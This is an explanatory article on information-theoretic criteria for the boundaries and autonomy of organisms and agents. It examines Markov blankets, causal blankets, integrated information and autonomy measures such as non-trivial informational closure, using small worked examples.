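# Information-theoretic alternatives to Markov blankets for defining individuality and autonomy

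## What does a Markov blanket say about a boundary, and what does it leave out?

Researchers in theoretical biology, artificial life and cognitive science use information theory to define what separates an organism, or any other agent, from its surroundings. The best-known proposal comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical account of self-organising systems. It marks off a system by a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, given their values, the variables inside are statistically independent of those outside. Rival proposals define a system by how well it predicts its own future, how far it determines its own next state, whether its parts form a causally integrated whole, or whether its information keeps it in existence.

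### Uncertainty and dependence, in coins

The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about its value. In bits, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the values X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most tosses come out as expected.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss and reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The measure is symmetric, so knowing the result also reduces the uncertainty about the report by 0.53 bits. The mutual information between two separate tosses is zero.

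Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information X provides about Y once Z is known. If two people watch one fair coin toss and each writes the result down correctly, their notes share 1 bit. Once the result of the toss is known, one note adds nothing about the other, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two fair coins tossed separately share no information, but if a referee announces only whether they match, anyone who hears the announcement can work out one coin from the other. Given the announcement, the coins therefore share 1 bit. Statisticians call a common effect, such as this announcement, a collider.

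The criteria apply these measures to a partition, which divides all the variables under study into a system S and its environment E. The measures can be calculated for any partition, however arbitrary, including one where S is half a bacterium and a drop of the water around it. A criterion of individuality therefore has to include a reason for preferring the whole bacterium.

### From graphs to cells

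The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are graphs without loops where each node is a variable and arrows run from a variable to those that depend on it directly. The blanket of a node consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes it has arrows to) and the other parents of those children. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, give an example with seven nodes. Node 5 has parents 2 and 3, has children 6 and 7, and shares a child with node 4, so its blanket is nodes 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Someone who knows those five nodes learns nothing more about node 5 from node 1. Node 4 has to be in the blanket because the shared child is a collider, so knowing its value makes its parents informative about each other, as the referee's announcement did for the coins. For statisticians,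 the blanket saves computation, since a program that estimates one variable can ignore everything beyond that variable's blanket.

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) applies the idea to physical systems that change over time and divides their variables into four groups. External states belong to the surroundings and internal states to the interior. The blanket lies between them and consists of sensory and active states. Sensory states respond to external states and influence internal states, but internal states do not influence them. Active states respond to internal states and influence external states, but external states do not influence them. In Friston's mapping of a cell, the chemistry inside the cell is internal, the membrane surface is sensory, the actin filaments of the cell's skeleton just beneath the membrane are active, and the fluid outside is external. *On Markov blankets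 and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) adds that a blanket need not be a membrane. The brain's blanket might consist of its sensory receptors and the junctions between nerve and muscle.

The condition itself applies at steady state, when the probabilities of the system's various states no longer change:

p(internal, external | sensory, active) = p(internal | sensory, active) × p(external | sensory, active)

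In the notation above, a Markov blanket requires that I(internal; external | sensory, active) = 0. The chemistry inside a cell may still be closely related to the chemistry outside, as long as the present state of the blanket accounts for the whole of that relation. Friston counts the internal states and the blanket together as the organism, so in a two-part partition the blanket falls within S.

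Friston's argument that a Markov blanket is the boundary of a living thing starts from the short range of most forces between molecules. A molecule deep in a cell affects the fluid outside only through the variables in between, which form the blanket. Given a blanket and a steady state, the internal and active states tend on average towards the configurations that the whole system occupies most often. Those configurations depend partly on external states that the internal states cannot reach directly. The interior therefore changes as though it held an estimate of the world outside, and the active states change as though they were keeping the system within its usual range. Mathematically, both reduce variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable the system's states are. This is appealing for biology because one statistical condition yields both a boundary and a reason why the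 thing behind it appears to maintain itself.

To illustrate the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles with short-range forces and chaotic internal chemistry. After 2,048 simulated seconds, he took the eight most densely interconnected particles as the interior. He identified their blanket from a record of which particles had come close enough to interact over the last 256 seconds, and found that it surrounded them. The chemistry of the interior predicted the movements of some external particles. For five of the 82, the prediction scored higher than the best result obtained with the external record reversed in time. Friston then stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, and in each case the cluster broke up.

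The soup is good evidence that a cluster with a blanket can hold together and that its chemistry helps it do so, but much weaker evidence that blankets pick out clusters, because Friston fixed the number of internal particles beforehand. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, presses this point by noting that in any network the blanket is defined only after someone has labelled some node as internal, and that a different label gives a different blanket.

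Bruineberg and colleagues use the example of the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can excite the patient's spinal neurons, and so can a command from the patient's own cortex. If the cortical command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is another parent of that child, so the hammer belongs to the patient's Markov blanket. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve the problem, because someone else could also move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then belong to the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the term "Markov blanket" covers two constructs. "Pearl blankets" are features of a statistician's model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be boundaries in the world, which requires further assumptions. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two are one construct in different mathematical settings, static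 inference for Pearl blankets and random processes in time for Friston blankets. That may be right about the mathematics, but it still leaves the hammer in the patient's blanket.

### Blankets everywhere

Friston raised the most serious difficulty in the 2013 paper itself. An animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei, and the universe probably holds uncountably many blankets. Friston asked whether this means "there is lifelike behaviour everywhere", and tentatively answered that living things have blankets of especially low entropy, because the arrangement of an organism's surface changes slowly compared with what lies on either side of it. But Friston immediately recognised that low entropy is not enough to distinguish living things, because a petrified stone has it too.

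Kirchhoff and colleagues give a simpler example of the problem. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam fall into step because each moves the beam slightly. Given the motion of the beam, the motions of the pendulums are independent, so the beam is a Markov blanket and, according to the theory, each clock infers the state of the other. Nobody wants to call the clocks autonomous, so Kirchhoff and colleagues reserve the word for systems that choose among actions by their expected consequences. This added requirement is what distinguishes the organism from the clock, since both have Markov blankets.

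Some critics made the opposite complaint, that interesting systems lack blankets. Friston had accepted one such case in 2013, when he argued that a candle flame could not have a blanket because the flux of gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a later defence of blankets, suggests that a newer formulation which allows for turnover of material may cover flames. It also cites a mathematical proof that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense". *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) is more doubtful about the older steady-state version, because the intuition that sparse connections produce a blanket came from graphs without loops, while an organism and its surroundings act on each other in a loop. Both positions can be true, since the proof concerns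 the limit of very many variables and the doubts concern particular models. But extending blankets to things like flames makes them less useful for telling organisms from everything else.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested whether conditioning on a spot's edge makes its inside and outside independent. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse, and at some settings it produces spots that grow, divide, compete for the chemical they feed on, and die. Pearson compared the average concentration in a spot's core with the average in a ring just outside it, across 96,315 observations. The two averages shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on the concentrations at the spot's edge lowered this only to 0.061, and conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the edge raised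 it to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, which makes it a collider, and conditioning on a collider can increase the dependence between its causes.

A thicker blanket worked better than the edge. A band of the surrounding medium about as wide as the spot's radius screened the core from what lay beyond, cutting the shared information from 0.173 nats to 0.005 or less. Pearson also tested disks of the same size in the gaps between spots, where there was nothing organism-like to enclose, and an even thinner band screened those. The test covers single instants in one regime of one model, and it uses crude averages. Because averaging can hide dependence but cannot create it, the evidence that the edge fails is stronger than the evidence that the band succeeds. Still, the empty disks provide measured support for Friston's worry, since diffusion over short distances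 produces the blanket whether or not there is anything inside.

### Individuality, autonomy and agency

Part of the trouble is that the word "boundary" conflates three questions. The first is individuality, or which parts belong to one thing and whether a thing found later is the same one. The second is autonomy, or how far the thing determines itself. The third is agency, or whether it acts for its own ends.

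Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use a set of small cases in *Defining Agency* to show that the answers can differ. They require an agent to define itself as an individual, to be an active source of its exchanges with the environment, and to regulate those exchanges by norms of its own, such as staying alive. The second condition is close to autonomy in the sense just given.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm at work? | Agent? |
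|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Source: Barandiaran and colleagues.*

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, call a system autonomous when it regenerates the internal constraints that keep it going. In their view, agency begins only when the system adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. Most information-theoretic measures use a weaker idea of autonomy, the degree to which a system's own state determines what it does next. A system can score high on such a measure without rebuilding itself.

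A Markov blanket bears most directly on individuality, but it accounts for it only partly. It separates an inside from an outside once an observer has proposed an inside. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent needs a different kind of boundary. An observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp as a "workplace", but if every individual needed an observer to draw its outline, that observer would need another, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because it produces and continually repairs its own membrane. The steady-state equation also does not address identity over time. A cell replaces its molecules and changes shape, and an equation about one moment does not connect today's blanket with tomorrow's.

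Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets* that the equation is symmetric, so swapping "internal" and "external" leaves it unchanged. The cell and the pond are screened from each other in the same way, so the equation can't show which of them, if either, is autonomous. Friston's labels "sensory" and "active" do have a direction, but that direction comes from extra assumptions about how the variables influence one another over time.

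Rosas and colleagues also object that the condition can exclude clear examples of agents. If the blanket's present state must account for everything that inside and outside share, then the inside cannot carry more information about the outside than it shares with its current senses and actions. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut fails this condition when nothing it now senses or does carries any trace of the place, because the blanket does not account for the relation between its memory and the nut's position. One repair is to condition on the blanket's whole history, as *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) does in its statement of the principle. The squirrel then passes if the history reaches back to the burial.

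The Markov blanket condition does not address agency, since it does not refer to ends or norms, or distinguish between things going well and going badly for the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all admit the same kind of steady-state description, and that we cannot tell from this description alone which of them produce their own boundaries.

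### What a criterion needs to be given

The alternatives to the Markov blanket differ in what they measure and in what an investigator must supply before measuring. Some of their disagreements arise from this second difference.

Some criteria score a given partition, while others search for the partition that scores best. Rosas and colleagues start from a division into two parts and derive the sensory and active variables from it, whereas *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) looks for blankets in data, including blankets that move. Searching avoids assuming in advance what the individual is, but it takes a lot of computation, because even twenty variables allow more than a million choices of S. An investigator still has to decide which variables to record.

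The evidence can come from observed statistics or from interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside and watches what follows. The two notes about one coin toss share a full bit of information by observation, but altering one note leaves the other unchanged. The blanket equation uses only observed statistics. Friston intervened when he disabled particles in the soup, and this showed that the cluster depended on those particles to stay together, which the equation could not show. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that correlations alone can settle who is acting, because a person who falls off a cliff and a person who dives from it follow nearly the same path through the air, and the difference lies in a split second at the edge.

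Finally, a criterion may describe a single moment or the transition from one moment to the next. For example, suppose one coin was tossed long ago and left on a table, and another is tossed every minute. To someone who hasn't looked, each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails at any given moment, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. But the first coin's present state gives 1 bit of information about its state a minute later, while the second coin's gives none.

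## Can a boundary be defined by what predicts the future?

A Markov blanket's present state has to account for all the information that the inside and outside share. The causal blanket, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops this requirement. An agent and its surroundings still interact through sensory and active variables, but these are defined as the features of one side's past that help to predict what the other side does next.

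### The memory problem

The objection that led to the causal blanket, that a squirrel remembering its buried nut has no Markov blanket, rests on a short piece of algebra. The information that internal states carry about external states can't exceed the information they carry about the external, sensory and active states taken together. That larger quantity is the sum I(internal; sensory, active) + I(internal; external | sensory, active), and the Markov blanket condition sets the second term to zero. So:

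I(internal; external) ≤ I(internal; sensory, active)

Suppose someone watches a coin land, and a friend then covers it with a cup. A minute later, the watcher's memory and the hidden coin still share 1 bit of information. But the watcher sees only the cup and is doing nothing that depends on how the coin fell, so the memory shares 0 bits with the watcher's present senses and actions. The inequality would require 1 to be no greater than 0, so the watcher has no Markov blanket with respect to the coin, although nobody would say the watcher's boundary disappeared when the cup came down.

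In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) defend the free energy principle by replying that the condition applies only at steady state. An observation, such as hearing a phone number, puts the system into a particular starting state. Until the effects of that state have faded, inside and outside may depend on each other in ways that the present blanket does not explain. Parr and colleagues illustrate this by simulating three variables (one internal, one external and one between them) designed to have a Markov blanket at steady state. They started all three at the value 1 and calculated how the probabilities changed under random fluctuations. Given the blanket, the inside and outside became dependent for a while and then independent again. They suggest measuring how long a memory lasts by how long I(internal; external | blanket) stays above zero.

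This removes the contradiction, but it means that an agent has no Markov blanket for as long as it remembers something that its blanket no longer reflects. It also treats remembering as a departure from steady state, although remembering can be part of a steady state. Suppose the friend tosses the coin again in one minute out of ten, chosen at random, and leaves it uncovered for that minute while the watcher memorises the result. Tossing, looking and remembering now happen at a constant rate, so the system is at steady state. At a random minute, the memory and the coin share 1 bit, while the memory and what the watcher sees share 0.1 bits. Given what the watcher sees, the memory and the coin still share 0.9 bits, so there is no blanket even at steady state.

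Such cases may be common. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examined systems with the pattern of connections that Friston's theory assumes and found that relatively few have an exact Markov blanket at steady state. When the connections are weak, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket to a first approximation. The next approximation generally brings back a dependence, which is a sum of terms that each multiply a blanket variable's connection to one side by its connection to the other. These terms cancel only for particular values. The main exception was a weakly connected system in which influence runs one way round a circle. Hesp (2022), in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, argues that the independence does emerge when subsystems are separable in time and interact only locally, though this would still limit the steady-state blanket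 to systems of that kind.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely a reason to expect a system's inside and outside to be independent given its present senses and actions. Under mild assumptions, however, they are independent given the history of those senses and actions.

Free-energy theorists have moved in the same direction. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) states the condition for paths, which are whole trajectories through time. Given the starting states, internal paths are independent of external ones exactly when neither side directly drives the other. Independence at steady state needs further constraints on how the system circulates among its states. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) uses paths to define a boundary, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for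 Macroscopic Physics Discovery* criticises earlier detection methods for focusing on the stationary distribution. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a LessWrong essay on AI safety, similarly describes an organism's boundary as an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket".

### Building a causal blanket

A complete history is a cumbersome boundary because it grows at every step and most of it makes no difference to what happens next. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues shorten it using computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science that studies how much of a process's past is needed to predict its future. Its central concept is the causal state, the set of all histories that give the same probabilities for the future. All histories of a repeatedly tossed fair coin belong to one causal state, because none of them helps predict the next toss. A light that alternates between on and off has two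 causal states.

To construct a causal blanket, an investigator groups histories in this way across a partition, once in each direction:

1. Take the possible histories of the environment. Put two of them in the same group if they give the same probabilities for the system's next state, whatever the system itself has done so far. The sensory variable records which group the actual history belongs to.
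2. Take the possible histories of the system and group them by what they predict about the environment's next state. The active variable records the group.

In a simple example, the system is a lamp and the environment is a child at its switch. Each second, the child either presses the switch or doesn't. The lamp is off at first, and an odd number of presses turns it on, except that a loose wire leaves it dark a tenth of the time. Ten seconds allow 1,024 sequences of pressing and not pressing, but to predict the lamp you only need to know whether the number of presses is odd, so the lamp's sensory variable has two values. If the child presses with probability 1/2 when the lamp is lit and 1/4 when it is dark, then to predict the child you only need to know whether the lamp is lit now, and this is the active variable.

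The example shows how far the construction departs from Friston's. The sensory variable is a feature of the child's history, not a surface or a sensor, and it can depend on presses made an hour ago. Because it is part of the child's history, it lies on the environment's side of the partition, whereas Friston counts sensory states as part of the organism.

Transfer entropy is a standard measure of information flow across such a boundary. It is the information that one side's history adds about the other side's next state, beyond what the other side's own history provides. From environment to system it is I(S';E|S), where S and E now stand for whole histories and S' for the system's next state. Because the sensory variable preserves every difference that matters to the prediction, it adds exactly as much information as the environment's full history would. If the environment's history never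 improves the prediction, all its histories fall into one group and the sensory variable carries no information.

A causal blanket is compatible with memory because it has to account only for what one side's past adds to a prediction of the other, not for all the information the two sides share. While the coin is under the cup, the watcher's next state follows from the watcher's own past, and the coin's next state follows from the coin's. The transfer entropy is therefore zero in both directions, so the 1 bit shared by the memory and the coin doesn't rule out the boundary.

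### Every partition has one

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues prove that any random process divided into two parts has a causal blanket, which is unique apart from the names given to the groups. The proof does not require a steady state or a limit on how far back the past matters.

Only one summary of the past is the coarsest that keeps all the information the past holds about the future. Keeping the entire past always preserves this information, which Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, compare to Funes, the character in Borges's story who cannot forget. Merging histories that give the same predictions loses nothing useful, but merging any further would combine histories that give different predictions, and information would be lost. Any other summary that preserves this information must therefore also keep those histories separate, though it may also keep some useless distinctions.

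But this proof is too general to identify organisms. It applies equally to a bacterium in a pond, half a bacterium plus a drop of water, and two stones on different continents, whose sensory and active variables each have only one value. So the existence of a causal blanket is no reason to prefer one partition to another.

The construction also answers only part of the complaint that Markov blankets are symmetric. It shows whether information crosses the boundary in one direction or both. But if the child and the lamp swap roles as system and environment, the sensory and active variables just swap names, so nothing in the mathematics identifies the child as the agent.

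### What the blanket cannot carry

Since existence alone doesn't single out a partition, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues measure how well each partition fits a perception-action loop, in which everything that passes between the two sides goes through the sensory and active variables. The misfit is I(S';E'|S,E), the information that the two next states still share when both histories are known. They describe this information as synergistic. The sensory and active variables summarise the two histories, so they can't account for anything the full histories leave unexplained.

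The remainder is one component of the partition's integrated information. One measure of integrated information is the number of bits lost at each step by predicting each side only from its own past. It is the sum of three terms:

integrated information = I(S';E|S) + I(E';S|E) + I(S';E'|S,E)

The first two terms are the transfer entropies, which the causal blanket captures, and the third is the remainder. Two partitions can therefore have the same integrated information even if only one of them is a good perception-action loop.

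Four small examples show how the terms differ. In the first, the system is the watcher's memory and the environment is the covered coin. In the second, two screens show the same random sequence of black and white frames. The third is the same, except that the second screen runs one frame behind the first. In the fourth, two coins are equally likely to start out matching or differing, and someone re-tosses both every minute in a way that preserves whether they match.

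| Case (all figures in bits) | Shared now | System to environment | Environment to system | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and covered coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two screens in step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second screen one frame behind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two coins re-tossed together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The screens in step and the re-tossed coins both leave a remainder of 1 bit, so the remainder doesn't distinguish the two situations, even though it arises for different reasons. The screens share a source that is missing from the record. The coins' two histories together determine whether the next faces will match, though neither history helps to predict either face. Only the coins show synergy in the strict sense of information that two sources give only when taken together.

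The remainder also cannot identify individuals when every variable is recorded and each one's next value depends only on the recorded past and its own independent random noise. Given that past, the next values are independent of one another, so the remainder is zero wherever the boundary is drawn. The same is true of any fully recorded deterministic system. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the remainder is zero for both a line around a moving pattern and a line through its middle. A large remainder is still a useful sign that the loop description is missing something, such as an unrecorded common cause, but a small one is no evidence that the boundary encloses an agent.

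### Time steps, hidden variables and beliefs

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory works in discrete time and does not deal with partial observation, and both limits affect the results. In the repeated coin game, if the investigator records once a minute, a new toss and the watcher's memory of it appear in the same step. Neither the coin's past nor the watcher's past predicts them, so they add to the remainder. If the investigator records every second, the toss appears in an earlier step than the memory, and the same information counts as transfer entropy. The quality of the boundary therefore depends partly on how often the investigator records.

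Unrecorded variables can cause a more serious error by making one side appear to influence the other when it does not. When the second screen runs a frame behind the first, the first screen's past predicts it perfectly and the transfer entropy is 1 bit, yet repainting the first screen would leave the second unchanged. The word "causal" here comes from computational mechanics, where it refers to prediction. To establish that one side influences the other, an investigator would still have to intervene.

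A hidden variable can also make the predictive description far larger than the thing it describes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* where the environment is a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, another holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. If one reading in ten is wrong, a reading of 1 after a reset makes it 90% likely that the bit is 1. If the agent holds the bit and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 98.8%, and after a third such reading it rises to 99.9%. Each probability gives a slightly different forecast of the next reading, so this two-state environment has infinitely many causal states.

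Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a simple controller that never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it. Long runs of readings no longer occur, and the combined system has only five causal states. A model of the environment limited to actions the controller might take has six, including one that stands for every action it never takes. They prove that a model restricted in this way has at most one more state than the combined system, while the unrestricted environment model has no such limit.

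An investigator who estimates a boundary from a recording of an agent sees only the histories that this agent and this environment produce together. If the agent's habits change, the groups that make up its causal blanket may change too, even if its body and the workings of its surroundings stay the same. Baltieri and colleagues therefore distinguish models of what the environment would do under any actions, what the agent would do under any observations, and what the two actually do together. A recording alone supports only the last, unless the agent happens to try everything.

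Rosas, Mediano and colleagues also leave open how causal blankets relate to inference. Friston argued that the interior changes as though it held an estimate of the world outside. A sensory variable identifies which differences in the environment matter to the system's next state, but the system's state isn't necessarily a belief about them. Baltieri and colleagues suggest, as future work, describing their models of agents and combined systems in terms of beliefs, as researchers already do for models of environments.

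Finding the partition is a separate problem, which Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) begin to address in *From monoliths to modules*. They break a large process into transducers, devices that use an internal memory to turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. A real device can't respond to inputs it hasn't yet received, so once its past inputs are known, its outputs up to now should not depend on its future inputs. A proposed division that breaks this rule has reversed a connection or left one out. Boyd and colleagues measure the violation, which they call acausality, from the observable signals alone, and look for the wiring diagram that minimizes it.

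This test can reject a proposed division, which checking whether a causal blanket exists cannot do. But so far it applies only to networks in which a component's past outputs never affect its future inputs. An agent's actions change what it senses next, so the method does not yet apply to the loop between an agent and its environment.

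## How much of its own next state does a system determine?

A causal blanket shows what each side of a boundary adds to predictions of the other, but not how far a system determines its own future. In a 2006 working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wrote that many fields, including artificial life, treat autonomy as a basic concept but have hardly any way to measure it. They start with how much information a system's present state gives about its next state, but it is hard to decide whether to attribute that information to the system or to its environment.

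### Two ways to divide the same information

Together, the present states of the system and the environment provide I(S';S,E) bits about the system's next state. One way to split this total is to count what the system provides first, and then add what the environment still contributes to someone who already knows the system's state. If H(S'|S) is the uncertainty about the next state that remains for someone who knows the present one, then:

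I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E)

= [H(S') − H(S'|S)] + [H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E)]

= I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

The first term of the last line is the system's self-prediction, A*. The second is environmental determination, nC, where the letters stand for "non-closure". Counting the environment first gives a different split:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

The last term here is the environment-conditioned autonomy, A. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) combines the two splits into one equation, A* + nC = A + I(S';E), and builds definitions of biological individuality from its terms.

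Both splits are correct, but they treat overlapping information differently. Suppose a café is either open or shut for a whole summer, with equal probability, and a sign in the street always shows which. The café's state today gives 1 bit about its state tomorrow, so A* is 1. The sign adds nothing for someone who has already looked at the café, so nC is 0. Someone who reads the sign first gets the whole bit from it, and looking at the café then adds nothing, so A is 0. A* gives the sensible answer if the café's owner sets the sign, and A gives it if an inspector sets the sign and the owner obeys, but a record of the café and the sign would look the same in both cases.

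### Four one-bit mechanisms

The measures disagree even when the system and its environment hold one bit each. In the first three rows of the table below, a fair coin toss sets the environment's bit at every step. In the fourth, a coin toss sets it before each run, and it stays fixed during the run. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

| Mechanism (all figures in bits) | Rule | A* | A | nC | I(S';E) | A* − A |
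|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own bit | S' = S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies a changing environment | S' = E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combines the two | S' = S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Copies a fixed environment | S' = E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first system starts each run at 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays there. Its present bit determines its next one, whatever the environment does, so A* and A are both 1. The second system takes the value of a new coin toss at each step. Its present bit is the result of the previous toss, which gives no information about the next one, so the system has no autonomy on either measure.

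The third system works like a lamp with a push button. A press switches the lamp to its opposite state, and without a press the lamp stays as it is. If someone presses the button at random half the time, a lit lamp is equally likely to be lit or dark a moment later, so the lamp's state alone gives no information about its next state and A* is 0. Knowing only whether someone pressed the button doesn't help either, because the lamp could have started lit or dark. The two facts together determine the next state, so the lamp's state provides 1 bit to someone who knows about the press (A = 1), and the press provides 1 bit to someone who knows the lamp's state (nC = 1). There is only 1 bit to predict, and A and nC come from different splits of that total, so adding them counts the same bit twice.

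The fourth system follows the same rule as the second, but its environment doesn't change. The shadow of a parked car under a street lamp is an example. A different car may be there on another night, but while a car is parked, the shadow's present shape perfectly predicts its shape a minute later. The shadow therefore gets a full score for self-prediction although it is only a passive imprint of the car, whereas the measure A correctly gives it 0.

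An environment that changes occasionally can also produce this effect. Suppose the environment's bit has a one-in-ten chance of differing from its value a minute earlier. A system that copies it every minute has an A* of 0.53 bits. If the bit can change at any second and the system copies it every second, A* measured from one second to the next is 0.98 bits. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical to these quantities, and for a copier, shortening the time step is enough to raise the score.

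The four mechanisms are also pure cases of the four ways in which two sources can inform us about a target. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, separate these with a method called partial information decomposition. Some information is unique to the system, some is unique to the environment, some is shared (either source would provide it), and some is synergistic. In these terms:

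A* = unique to the system + shared

A = unique to the system + synergy

A* − A = shared − synergy

The bit is unique to the system in the first row of the table, unique to the environment in the second, synergistic in the third and shared in the fourth. Most real systems mix all four, and researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate the parts in mixed cases. Shared and synergistic information can also cancel in the subtraction A* − A. A system with two bits, one copying a fixed environment and the other working like the push-button lamp, has 1 bit of each, so A* − A is 0, as it is for a system that keeps its own bit.

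### What each measure assumes

*Autonomy* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) recommends A when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not interact synergistically. If the environment could explain a resemblance between the system's successive states, that resemblance can't then be due to the system's effect on the environment, so it makes sense to discount it. The paper recommends A* when the system has full control over its environment. The environment then carries traces of the system, and discounting them would remove the system's own contribution, as it did for the café whose owner set the sign. Ingel and colleagues note that A shrinks as an agent gains control of its environment, whereas a measure of autonomy should grow. Most organisms fall between these two extremes, so neither recommendation applies to them.

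It is easier to see what A requires when it is written as a difference between two uncertainties:

A = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E)

The first is how uncertain the next state is given the environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this non-heteronomy, meaning that the environment doesn't determine the system. The second is how uncertain the next state is given both the environment and the system's current state. A system that sets its state at every step by tossing its own coin scores 1 bit on both, so its A is 0, because neither its environment nor its current state determines what it does next. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a system's under-determination and its self-determination.

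Discounting only the environment's present state can leave some of its influence in place. Suppose a system stores its environment's last three coin tosses and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Two of the three stored tosses carry over into the next state, so A is 2 bits, although every toss came from outside. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a version that conditions on several past states of the environment:

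A_m = I(S'; S | E and the m states of the environment before it)

For the system that stores three tosses, A_1 is 1 bit and A_2 is 0. In a 2009 summary of the work, Bertschinger reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. This example shows one reason to expect it, since stored information counts as autonomy until the investigator looks back far enough to find its source.

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) asks whether remembered facts about the environment should count towards autonomy. One reason to count them is that a squirrel acting on a memory from last autumn depends less on its immediate surroundings than one following a scent. But a tape recorder also stores what happened earlier. Conditioning on a longer history of the environment excludes such memories in both cases. However, if a deterministic system always starts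 in the same state, the complete history of its environment fixes everything it does afterwards, so A falls to zero however complex its internal workings. Given the whole history, any remaining autonomy comes from differences in how the system started or from randomness inside it.

### Closure, and whether it amounts to modelling

A system is informationally closed when nC = 0, meaning that once the system's present state is known, the environment's present state gives no further information about the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues stress that the environment can still act on such a system, as long as those effects can be predicted from the system's own state. The shadow of the parked car is informationally closed, even though the car and the street lamp fully determine it.

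Closure has a consequence that an investigator can check without recording the environment. Krakauer and colleagues show that when the system and the environment together contain everything relevant to the next step, nC is the sum of two parts:

nC = I(S';S₋₁|S) + I(S';E|S₋₁,S)

Here S₋₁ is the system's previous state. Neither part can be negative, so in a closed system, knowing the previous state as well as the present one can't improve predictions of the next. Suppose a lamp copies a repeating signal of on, on, off, off. If the lamp is lit now, it is equally likely to be lit or dark at the next step, but knowing whether it was lit at the last step makes the next one certain. So something besides the lamp's present state carries information about its next state, and the lamp isn't closed. A system can pass this test without being closed, though. If a system copies fresh coin tosses, its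 previous state never helps with prediction, but its next state comes entirely from outside.

A system can be closed for the trivial reason that it has nothing to do with its environment, like the one that keeps its own bit. To find the more interesting cases, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC. It is A* − A, and rearranging the equation that joins the two splits gives it a second form:

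NTIC = A* − A = I(S';E) − nC

The second form is the information the environment provides about the system's next state, minus the information it still provides once the system's current state is known. NTIC is high when the environment is informative about what the system will do next but the system's own state already contains that information. For the push-button lamp, NTIC is −1 bit, because the environment provides no information by itself and one bit once the lamp's current state is known.

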